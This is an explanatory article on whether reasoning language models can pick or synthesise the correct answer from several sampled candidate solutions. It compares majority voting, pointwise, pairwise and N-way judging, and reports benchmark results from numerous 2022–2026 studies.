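# Can reasoning models pick out the correct answer among several candidate solutions?

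## What is an implicit verifier, and how is its skill measured?

A large language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from the continuations that its training has made likely, so it may produce eight different solutions if asked the same question eight times. Repeated sampling uses this variation by giving the model one problem many times, keeping every attempt, and returning one final answer. Each attempt is called a candidate, and the written steps that lead to its final answer are its reasoning trace. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and its traces can run to thousands of words.

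Once a model has written several candidate solutions, something has to settle on a final answer. Tests can do this for a computer program, but often there is no answer key and nothing to run. One option then is to give the candidates back to the same model and ask for a single answer. A model in this role is an aggregator. It is also an implicit verifier, because any checking it does is part of producing that answer, and it gives no score or verdict on any candidate.

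### Pass@1, pass@k and the vote

Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Researchers also call pass@k coverage, or the oracle score, because a picker with the answer key would achieve it. It is the highest possible score for any method that only picks among those k candidates.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that k attempts include at least one success (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.10, eight attempts give 57%. The formula applies to each problem separately, and averaging p across problems first can overstate pass@k. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@2 is 50%, but putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula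 gives 75%.

Majority voting is the simplest way to pick. It returns the most frequent final answer and ignores how the candidates got there.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting to this setting under the name self-consistency. They reasoned that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Voting needs answers that match exactly, so Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, had the model read all the candidates in one prompt and select the most consistent one. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, this scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against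 90.4% for voting, and it also worked on summaries, which have no matching answers to count. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest gain from voting or a reward model (a separately trained model that scores solutions) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Rare correct answers raise pass@k but do not change which answer is the most common. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of samples grows without limit, voting accuracy converges to a fixed value that depends only on how the model distributes its answers.

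### Where the checking happens

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by how they verify candidate solutions. In external verification, something other than the generating model judges the candidates, such as a compiler, a test suite or a reward model. In self-verification, the model explicitly judges whether its own candidates are correct, with a score or a verdict. The paper counts fine-tuning the model to be a better judge as external verification, since it amounts to learning a verifier. In implicit verification, the model produces an answer without first giving a verdict on the candidates. The paper's own method, which applies aggregation repeatedly, belongs to this last category.

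They also count majority voting as implicit, which stretches the word somewhat, since a vote counter reads no reasoning. It relies on the model reaching right answers more consistently than wrong ones. An aggregator reads the traces and could in principle notice that five agreeing candidates all made the same mistake. Universal self-consistency falls between the two, since the model reads everything but is told to look for agreement. Chen and colleagues found that its picks matched the vote more often than either method got the answer right, so agreement is easier for a model to judge than correctness.

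Aggregators also differ in whether they select one of the existing candidates or synthesise a new solution after reading them. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define an aggregator as any function from a question and a set of reasoning traces to one answer, which covers both methods. They point out that rules such as voting discard the correct steps in traces that reach a wrong answer. Synthesis can reuse those steps in the new solution.

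### One problem, eight candidates

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Five of the candidate solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The correct answer is 15.

| Method | Two candidates end in 15 | If no candidate ended in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | right a quarter of the time | always wrong |
| Majority voting | returns 12, wrong | always wrong |
| Perfect selector | returns 15, right | always wrong |
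| Synthesiser | may return 15, 12, 20 or a new number | may still return 15 |

Pass@1 on this problem is 25%, and pass@8 is 100%. For values of k in between, Brown and colleagues use a standard estimator. With N candidates, of which c are correct, pass@k is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C counts the ways to choose. Here that gives 46% for two candidates and 79% for four. One random candidate is right a quarter of the time, but the vote over all eight is never right. The correct answer, 15, is outnumbered, and reading the candidates could help most in such cases.

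If the synthesiser returns 15, we cannot tell from the answer alone how it got there. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, lists the possible routes: the model may have adopted a correct candidate, combined useful steps from several flawed ones, or ignored them all and solved the problem again.

### The accounting identity

The accuracy of any aggregator splits into two parts, according to whether a correct candidate was there to find:

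accuracy = P(correct candidate present) × P(correct output given present) + P(absent) × P(correct output given absent)

Suppose a correct candidate is present on 80% of problems, and the aggregator answers 90% of those correctly and 10% of the other 20%. Its accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. A pure selector can only choose among the candidates, so it gets none of the other 20% right and its accuracy is 72%. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write a selector's accuracy as coverage times conversion, which here is 80% times 90%. They call this "elementary accounting", useful for finding where an opportunity was lost.

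Five low-cost models each judged their own candidate programs on 100 coding tasks, and 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Keeping the first non-empty candidate whenever the judge returned nothing usable raised that number to 437. The original total had therefore counted 61 failures caused by missing output as if they were errors of judgement.

A synthesiser can answer correctly even when every candidate is wrong, so for it the last factor is not zero. Farmanfarmaian gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, sets of four wrong candidates, and it still answered 15.5% correctly on two 2025 mathematics competitions. Wu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with eight wrong candidates per problem and got 32.9% on AIME 2025, one of the same competitions. Voting among those candidates necessarily scores zero. The successes may come only from the model making another attempt at the problem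 during the aggregation call, rather than from repairing the candidates' reasoning.

### Headroom recovered

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of selection skill, since it mostly reflects how good the candidates were. The better question is how much of the available improvement a method captures:

headroom recovered = (accuracy of the method − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

A random pick scores 0% and a perfect selector scores 100%. Scores can also be negative, as in the example above, where voting scores (0 − 25) / (100 − 25), or −33%. A synthesiser can in principle exceed 100%, because pass@k does not limit its accuracy.

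*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tests a selector on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the issues in a single attempt. With eight attempts per issue, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the issues, and the selector picked a correct one for 76.4%. The selector therefore gained 9.4 of a possible 12.0 points, or 78.3% of the headroom, though the decimal may not be reliable because the single-attempt figure comes from a separate run. Conversion, the selector's success rate on issues where a correct fix was available, was higher at 97%, but a random pick would already have reached about 85%.

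*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures headroom from majority voting instead of pass@1. If pass@1 is 50%, majority voting is 60% and pass@k is 80%, a method that scores 65% recovers half of the headroom measured from pass@1, but only a quarter of the headroom measured from voting. Under either definition, the measure is undefined when there is no headroom and unreliable when there is very little.

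Headroom recovered is also a net figure, which subtracts the correct answers a selector spoils from the wrong ones it fixes. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) reports the two separately. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a selector from the same model family as the generator (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) fixed 199 answers and spoiled 98, compared with keeping the first candidate every time. A user who can't tolerate losing correct answers would want both numbers.

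Correlation between a judge's scores and the truth is often used instead of these measures, but it can mislead badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference quality ratings at 0.47, but picking the top-scored response recovered only 21.0% of the headroom. Much of the correlation came from prompts where the responses were all good or all bad, and recognising those prompts doesn't help a judge choose among four responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Rank AUC is the probability that a judge ranks a random correct candidate above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). It can mislead in the same way when computed over candidates from many problems at once, because a judge could score well just by noticing which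 problems are easy.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope behind implicit verification is that models are better at judging solutions than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the psychology of memory, where people recognise a name they could not recall, and to the P versus NP question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

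*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument precise for chains of deduction. It treats each intermediate conclusion as a point and each valid inference as an arrow between points. Solving the problem means finding a route from the premises to the conclusion among many wrong turnings, while checking a proposed solution only requires confirming that the arrow for each step exists. These checks are independent, so a transformer (the network design behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can in principle do them all at once, in a single pass. Finding the route is harder because, when a step may need several earlier results together, no such network can do it in one pass unless TC⁰ and P, two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, are equal. A reasoning model that writes out thousands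 of steps escapes the one-pass limit, so for such models the theorem is better read as a comparison of how much work the two tasks take.

There is some evidence that real traces contain reasoning a checker could follow. Brown and colleagues hand-graded 105 traces in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem. The reasoning was valid in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own steps on difficult open-ended mathematics. Except on a few problems, they agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. That is encouraging, but a model with no skill at checking could get the same result by rejecting every step, wherever most steps were wrong. If it approved every step, the two shares would be equal.

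None of this guarantees that a model can check its own work. The argument from deduction chains assumes that each step is easy to judge. When the problem does not spell out the valid inferences, Feng and colleagues assume that the model has stored them correctly in training. A model that has learned a false rule will write a false step and then accept it when checking. A model that misreads the question can also miss its error, because every later step may follow correctly from the misreading. And the theorem describes what some network of a given shape could compute, not what training has taught any particular model to do.

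The gap does not always appear in practice either. *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier test that found no gap for Qwen-2 on factual questions, although the paper disputes that the gap is really absent there. It also cites another study in which models generated better than they verified.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that more sampling cannot make up for a selector's inability to judge candidates. In their construction, all but one of a large number of options are good, and the selector has no information about which one is bad. Sampling almost always produces good candidates, but the selector has no basis for preferring one to another. Even a weak signal can be enough, however. If a model picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time, the majority of 151 independent comparisons is wrong less than 5% of the time. If it picks the better one only 40% of the time, the majority is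 almost certain to be wrong. The comparisons are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that misreads a step once is likely to misread it again.

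## Does comparing candidates work better than judging each one alone?

A model can judge its own candidates separately or together. In pointwise judging, it gives each candidate a score or verdict without seeing the others. In pairwise judging, it compares two candidates and picks the better one. In N-way judging, it reads a whole set and picks one. All three methods only select from existing candidates, so their accuracy can't exceed pass@k.

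### What a second candidate adds

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) gives an example from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The problem states three equations in the logarithms of three positive numbers x, y and z, and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. Reversing the sign of all three logarithms leaves the equations unchanged, so there are two solutions, one with xyz = 576 and one with xyz = 1/576, which is the correct answer. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, attempted the problem 128 times. It gave the same wrong answer 67 times and the right one 45 times, so majority voting picks the wrong answer.

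The wrong solutions assume that x, y and z are greater than 1, although the problem only says that they are positive. The researchers had the model rate one of these solutions from 1 to 10, twenty times alone and twenty times in random groups of four. It got a 10 in 19 of the 20 ratings when rated alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the 20 when rated in a group. In one group, three solutions gave the answer 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the conflict, traced it to the assumption, checked that 1/576 satisfied the equations, and gave the correct solution a 10 and the others a 1.

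A disagreement between candidates shows where an error may lie, which should help if models are better at recognising errors than at finding them. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that language models often overlooked mistakes in reasoning but could identify them when told the location. Comparing candidates doesn't provide this clue when they all make the same mistake.

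Comparison may also help because scores tend to bunch at the top of the scale when a model rates each candidate alone. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small open model, rate 16 of its own programs for a coding problem. Only four were correct, but twelve got 10 out of 10, and the one it selected was too slow on large inputs. On another problem, the only correct program got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10. An 8 can mean different things in separate calls, whereas two ratings from the same call at least come from the same reading of the problem.

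Some of the weakness of judging candidates alone comes from scoring them on a coarse scale. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report that whole-number scores tied 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. They instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned to it. The judge then ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1% when they used only its most likely score. A judge that scores each candidate alone could use the same method.

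### Fifty verdicts and a tie-break

Zhao and colleagues combined pointwise and pairwise judging in one procedure, with Gemini 1.5 Pro (the September 2024 version) as both solver and judge:

1. The model writes 200 candidates for a question.
2. It checks each candidate up to 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and says whether the final answer is correct. The candidate's score is the share of checks that it passes.
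3. If the three best candidates score within five percentage points of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. It finds the points where two solutions diverge and decides which is right at each. The candidate that wins the most pairings is the final choice.

Leaving out the third step shows what the comparisons contributed. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions.

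| Benchmark | Questions | Majority voting | Pointwise only | With pairwise tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (second exam) | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, pointwise judging alone got three fewer questions right than the vote, while adding the tie-break got seven more right than the vote. The three best candidates there had an average score of nearly 90%, so the pointwise scores hardly separated them. On LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic puzzles, pointwise judging accounted for 19 of the 22 extra correct answers. On AIME, the tie-break changed the score by one question. Each figure comes from a single run.

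The paper's most striking success came from judging each candidate alone. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates answered 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model gave that candidate a score of 98%, while no candidate that answered 1 scored above 36%. The nearest rival apparently scored 76%, too far behind to trigger a tie-break comparison. Pointwise judging can therefore pick out a very rare correct answer, at least when the model checks each candidate many times. However, the full procedure cost about $650 for one AIME question at the prices of the time.

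Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that might fool it. They measured this on questions that had at least one correct candidate and that voting did not already answer correctly, and they kept the number of checks per candidate fixed. They call this implicit scaling, and their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly and rigorously written, which makes it easier to recognise.

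The effect may not be general. Buvanesh and colleagues ran a pairwise tournament on coding problems with GPT-OSS-20B and increased the pool from 8 to 128 candidates. Accuracy rose only modestly, and the gap between accuracy and pass@k grew from about 5 points to about 11, so the tournament picked a correct answer on a smaller share of the problems that had one in the pool.

The careful prompts also reduced errors. On 120 candidate solutions to six AIME 2023 questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 7% of correct solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones. Without the instruction to rewrite the solution, those rates rose to 11% and 12%. To see how models judge without such help, Zhao and colleagues hand-picked pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution from those left over from their experiments, and gave other models little more than a description of the task. A model judged one solution in the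 pointwise test, while in the pairwise test it saw both, with a hint to look for disagreements.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Average of the two | Right choice when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
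| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The average column can be compared directly with the results for judging both solutions together, because it equals the probability that a judge would pick the correct solution if it gave each one a separate verdict and tossed a coin when the verdicts agreed. By this measure, seeing both solutions helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It made almost no difference to three of the others, and GPT-4o did worse than chance. These are old models and unusually hard pairs, but the results suggest that showing a model two solutions does not by itself make it compare them well.

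### Reading the whole set at once

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) puts up to 16 candidates in one prompt. The model's instructions are to group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between answers, eliminate solutions with clear errors, examine the rest in detail, and return the number of the best one. They also include weighing efficiency and "sophistication of method", which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

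Larger pools go through knockout rounds. With 64 candidates, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, then chooses among the four winners, which takes five calls in two rounds. A knockout between pairs would take 63 calls in six rounds. The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, limits each group to 16. QwQ-32B, the open reasoning model from Alibaba that the researchers tested most, has a window of 40,960 tokens (word pieces), which must hold both the prompt and the model's reasoning.

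Full reasoning traces would fill that space quickly, so the judge sees summaries. Showing the full traces had no significant benefit in early experiments. Summaries of QwQ's solutions worked slightly better when a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote them than when QwQ did, so the procedure does not rely purely on a model judging its own words.

The main test used 256 problems from AIME and HMMT in 2024 and 2025. QwQ-32B averaged 60.0% on a single attempt, and its pass@64 was 85.2%. Majority voting scored 68.4%, which closed 33% of the gap between those two scores. Pointwise judging by the same model scored 69.1% (36% of the gap), and a reward model scored lower than majority voting. One run of N-way selection scored 72.1%, and a vote over eight runs scored 73.4% (53% of the gap). The best N-way result beat pointwise judging by 11 problems out of 256.

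The number of candidates compared at a time hardly mattered. A single run scored between 72.1% and 72.6% with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. On these problems, the advantage came from comparing candidates at all, and larger groups only reduced the number of model calls.

The simplest alternative to selection is to use the same computation to sample more candidates and take a vote. Toshniwal and colleagues compared N attempts followed by N rounds of selection with 2N attempts followed by a vote. For QwQ-32B, selection was better at every value of N they tried, with 71.9% against 68.0% when N was 16. For the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, voting was slightly better when N was 4 (82.8% against 82.4%), but selection was better when N was 16 (87.1% against 84.4%). The two methods used the same number of calls, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. Selection also takes longer, since it can't begin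 until all the candidates are finished.

GenSelect grew out of an entry to the second AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO-2), a contest with 50 unpublished problems and tight limits on computing time. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) write that comparing solutions worked significantly better in early experiments than judging each one alone, but they give no figures. They trained models to select among solutions but could not fit selection into the time limit, so their winning entry, which solved 34 of the 50 problems, did not use it.

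They also found that returns diminished beyond 16 solutions per prompt and that results became unstable with more than 32 candidates. They attributed the instability to no longer being able to show all the solutions in one prompt. They drew random sets of 16 and took a vote over eight selections, rather than using knockout rounds. If only one of 64 candidates is correct, a random set of 16 includes it a quarter of the time. The judge would therefore see it in about two of the eight prompts, and it would usually lose the vote even if the judge chose it both times. A knockout shows the judge every candidate at least once, which may be why the later version worked with 64.

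### A tournament of pairs

V1-Infer, the selection method in *V1*, builds a ranking from many pairwise judgements. (The paper also trains models to judge in pairs.) For each pair, the model reasons about both candidates and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the margin determines how much the result counts:

w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, 0.1)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two ratings. The largest possible margin is 9, so the weight w runs from 0.1 to 1, and even a tie counts for something. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate:

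μ = Σ(w × v) / Σw

The sums run over all the candidate's comparisons, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose three candidates A, B and C meet as follows.

| Pair | Ratings | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 and 3 | A | 6/9 |
| B and C | 6 and 5 | B | 1/9 |
| C and A | 8 and 7 | C | 1/9 |

Each candidate has one win and one loss, so counting wins leaves a three-way tie. With weights, A scores (6/9) / (7/9) = 0.86, C scores (1/9) / (2/9) = 0.50, and B scores (1/9) / (7/9) = 0.14. V1-Infer returns A because A's win was decisive and its loss was narrow. However, the weights only matter relative to a candidate's other results, so a candidate can finish first with only narrow wins. If C had also beaten B by 6 to 5, its two narrow wins would have given it a score of 1, ahead of A.

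Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 calls. V1-Infer uses 16, 32 or 48, in two phases. The coverage phase continues until each candidate has been compared with at least two others, so that no candidate is judged on a single unlucky pairing. When a candidate needs more comparisons, this phase pairs it, where possible, with one whose current score is close. With 16 candidates, the phase takes at least 16 calls, so it uses every call in a 16-call run.

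The second phase follows the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar records. It sorts the candidates by score and compares those near each other in the ranking, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. These comparisons are meant to give more information about the final ranking than comparisons with an obvious winner.

Singh and colleagues tested both methods with 16 candidates per problem. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1% with pointwise judging, which rates each candidate alone, and 73.3% with V1-Infer, which compares candidates. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 39.4% to 46.1%. On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, V1-Infer beat pointwise judging by 8.6 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 points with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On HMMT 2025, the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but if the set had the usual 30 problems,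 those are gains of only three and two problems.

The largest improvement came on the hard problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench, where GPT-OSS-20B rose from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9%. Judging each candidate alone would probably have produced some of that 23.7-point gain too. Hard problems leave the most room for any selection method to raise the score, as long as some of the candidates are correct. On easy problems, a single attempt already scored 99.3%.

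The method also worked on real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, which come from Python projects. It then judged the patches using only the issue description and the changed lines of code, without test results. Always taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues (79), pointwise judging resolved 28.3% (85), and V1-Infer resolved 33.3% (100).

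In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure with a draggable legend. Pointwise judging chose a patch that changed only the legend code, while V1-Infer chose one that fixed the underlying class, which also handles draggable annotations. Comparison can mislead, however, because a longer patch can look more thorough next to a simple one. On an issue in the web framework Django, V1-Infer chose an elaborate patch across two files that broke something else, while pointwise judging chose the short, correct one.

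The examples may also show why pointwise judging did little better than taking the first patch. In the five rankings the paper prints, the pointwise order mostly follows the patches' index numbers, and the first patch came top in three. This pattern would appear if most patches got the same score and ties went to the earliest.

### The order of the candidates

When a judge compares two candidates, its verdict can depend on which comes first, an error that judging each one alone avoids. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) measured how often a judge preferred the first of two solutions, which an unbiased judge would do half the time. When GPT-5-mini judged solutions by GPT-5.2, it chose the first in only 32% to 36% of comparisons, depending on the task. When it compared solutions by Qwen3-8B to HMMT problems, it chose the first 68% of the time. Because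 the direction of the bias depends on the material being judged, a fixed correction would not remove it.

A judge whose choice depends on the order of the candidates is not necessarily guessing. *Tampered ML* (2026) shows models two designs for a machine-learning study, the original and a copy with a planted flaw. Models often picked the original in one order but not in the other. For cases where Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, a second model checked its explanations and found that 92.0% identified the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently detect the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order of the designs.

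Long lists have a similar problem. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that as the number of options grows, models increasingly choose those near the start of the list, even though the correct options are evenly spread. The effect on N-way judging may be smaller, because the paper's longest lists have 160 options, far more than a GenSelect prompt, and the options are not worked solutions.

The usual remedy for position bias is to vary the order of the candidates. Guan and Du show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. They accept the preference if the two verdicts agree and otherwise choose at random. Kwok and colleagues use a method that takes less compute for their first round. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in first place and once in second, and a constant preference for one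 position cancels out on average. Toshniwal and colleagues shuffle the candidates and repeat the selection up to 32 times. V1-Infer, as published, has no step for showing a pair in both orders.

Repeating a judgement does not reduce the effect of candidate order unless the candidates are shuffled. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for abstract visual puzzles that runs its judge three times with the candidates in the same order. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that the judge may also favour longer traces and familiar formats. Shuffling would not remove those preferences, because a trace's length and format do not depend on its position.

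### Did pointwise judging get a fair trial?

Many of these experiments gave comparison more computation than pointwise judging. In the main tests of V1-Infer, the pointwise judge rated each candidate once, which takes 16 calls, while the tournament could use up to 48. Singh and colleagues also ran a test with equal budgets of 64 calls. The pointwise method generated 32 candidates and rated each once, while V1-Infer generated 16 and made 48 comparisons. On coding problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% with pointwise rating and 45% with V1-Infer. But extra candidates help little when the judge gives most of them a 10. A fairer test would have used the extra calls to rate the same candidates again and average the results. The GenSelect experiment did use several pointwise verdicts per solution, but the paper does not report how many.

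Buvanesh and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B chose among 128 candidates using three methods with the same dollar budget. The methods were repeated pointwise scoring, V1-Infer, and the team's own method, which scores candidates in random groups of four. On HMMT and a set of logic games, the group method beat the better of the other two by 2 to 7 points. On LiveCodeBench, all three reached about the same peak accuracy. The large advantage of comparison on code in the earlier paper therefore seems to be due in good part to testing it against single ratings, although the pools in this test were also eight times larger.

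Averaging repeated scores removes errors that vary from one reading to the next, but not mistakes the judge makes every time, such as its misjudgment of the solution that answered 576. Buvanesh and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately and found more of the persistent kind in pointwise scoring than in joint scoring. On code, however, persistent errors increased when the jointly scored groups grew from four to eight. Even groups of four were 14.3 points below pass@128 on average.

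The same experiments cast doubt on the Swiss phase. In Singh and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, their pairing scheme scored 76.3% and random pairing scored 72.5%, a difference of about five problems out of 131. With 128 candidates and equal compute, Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs ranked candidates at least as well as V1-Infer's pairs. Closely matched candidates are harder to judge, so the results of comparing them vary more between runs, which seems to cancel the benefit of focusing on them.

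Guan and Du instead controlled for what the judge is told to look for. Their method uses five judges for each pair, each with its own instructions. For AIME problems, one looks at edge cases, one at unit conversions, one at domain knowledge and two at general correctness. In the pointwise version, the same five judges approve or reject each candidate alone. When GPT-5-mini judged its own solutions to 93 HMMT problems, the pairwise version scored 35.5% and the pointwise version 29.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.7% and 32.3%, though a simple vote reached 37.6%, one problem fewer than the pairwise version. This comparison was not quite even either, because the pairwise version can use up to four times as much input text and five yes-or-no votes leave many candidates tied.

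They also tried a pairwise judge with no special instructions, asking it five times per pair which solution was better. It did worse than the pointwise judge with the five sets of instructions in nine of ten tests. On AIME problems, with GPT-5.2 as the solver and GPT-5-mini as the judge, plain comparison scored 69.3%, the pointwise judge with instructions 78.0%, and comparison with the same instructions 82.7%. Adding the instructions to plain comparison therefore raised the score by 13.4 points, while switching from pointwise to pairwise judging with the same instructions raised it by 4.7.

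## When a model writes a new answer from several, does it check them, copy one or start afresh?

Every method in the last section returns one of the existing candidates. When a model instead writes a correct new answer from several candidates, it may have recognised a correct one, combined correct steps from flawed candidates, solved the problem again, or followed the most frequent answer without judging the reasoning behind it. Only the first two depend on telling good reasoning from bad.

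| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The model often succeeds when the correct answer is present but outnumbered |
| Following the most frequent answer | It succeeds when the correct answer leads the count, and does as well from the answers alone |
| Recombination | Given only wrong candidates, it succeeds more often than it would from the problem alone |
| Fresh solve | It succeeds about as often as it would from the problem alone, whatever the candidates contain |

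The predictions overlap somewhat. A model can sometimes recognise a correct answer without seeing any reasoning, such as by substituting it into the equations, and it may well use different methods on different problems.

### A control without candidates

In August 2026, Farmanfarmaian tested some of these explanations by giving the same model the problem alone and comparing the results. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, first wrote 24 solutions to each of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT. Farmanfarmaian then assembled 472 sets of four candidates in which none, exactly one, or at least two were correct.

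For each set of four solutions, the model produced three new answers. In aggregation, it saw the problem and the four solutions, each under a header giving its final answer, with instructions to reuse correct reasoning, fix mistakes and work out the solution itself. In the answers-only condition, it saw the problem and only the final answers from the four solutions. In the fresh solve, it saw only the problem. The sampling settings and the limit of 16,384 output tokens were the same throughout. Voting used the four existing answers, so it needed no further model calls.

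| Correct candidates among the four | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Answers only | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 67.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 71.0% | 96.0% |

The fresh-solve score increases from the top row to the bottom because problems that yield more correct candidates are easier, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

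When every candidate was wrong, the model scored 12.3 percentage points lower after reading them than when it solved the problems afresh, so its correct answers there need not have come from recombining candidates. The evidence for this loss is fairly weak. Only about 20 of the 55 problems had different scores under the two conditions, and the corrected p-value was 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025. Farmanfarmaian also added HMMT only after the AIME result was inconclusive, following a rule fixed in advance, but introduced the statistical correction for this addition after the data were in. A rerun with new responses to the same sets gave a similar loss of 11.8 points, or 15.9 points when scored on the last answer in each response instead of the first.

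Most of the loss came from problems that the model could sometimes solve. When at least one of its 24 original solutions was correct, aggregating four wrong ones scored 33.3% on AIME, compared with 52.8% for a fresh solve. On HMMT, the scores were 7.7% and 36.5%. Recombination would be most valuable on problems where all 24 solutions were wrong, but neither method solved any of those on AIME. On HMMT, aggregation succeeded on six of 60 sets and a fresh solve on four, a difference too small to mean much.

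With exactly one correct candidate, aggregation was 24.2 points more accurate than a fresh solve on average, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level in a test that counts the problems favouring each method (p = 0.0755). Aggregation was also far more accurate than voting, but voting had almost no chance here because a single correct answer among four can win only if all four answers differ and the tie-break favours it. A random pick, which would be right 25% of the time, is a better comparison for aggregation's 67.2%. The model probably recognised some correct candidates, but some of its correct answers must have come on problems it could have solved anyway.

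With two or more correct candidates, aggregation beat a fresh solve by 29.0 points (corrected p = 0.0133). Voting scored 7.3 points higher than aggregation, but the difference was inconclusive, with voting ahead on ten problems and aggregation on four (p = 0.180). This time the construction favours voting, because two correct answers out of four can at worst tie with two matching wrong ones, unless the correct answers are written in different forms and counted as different.

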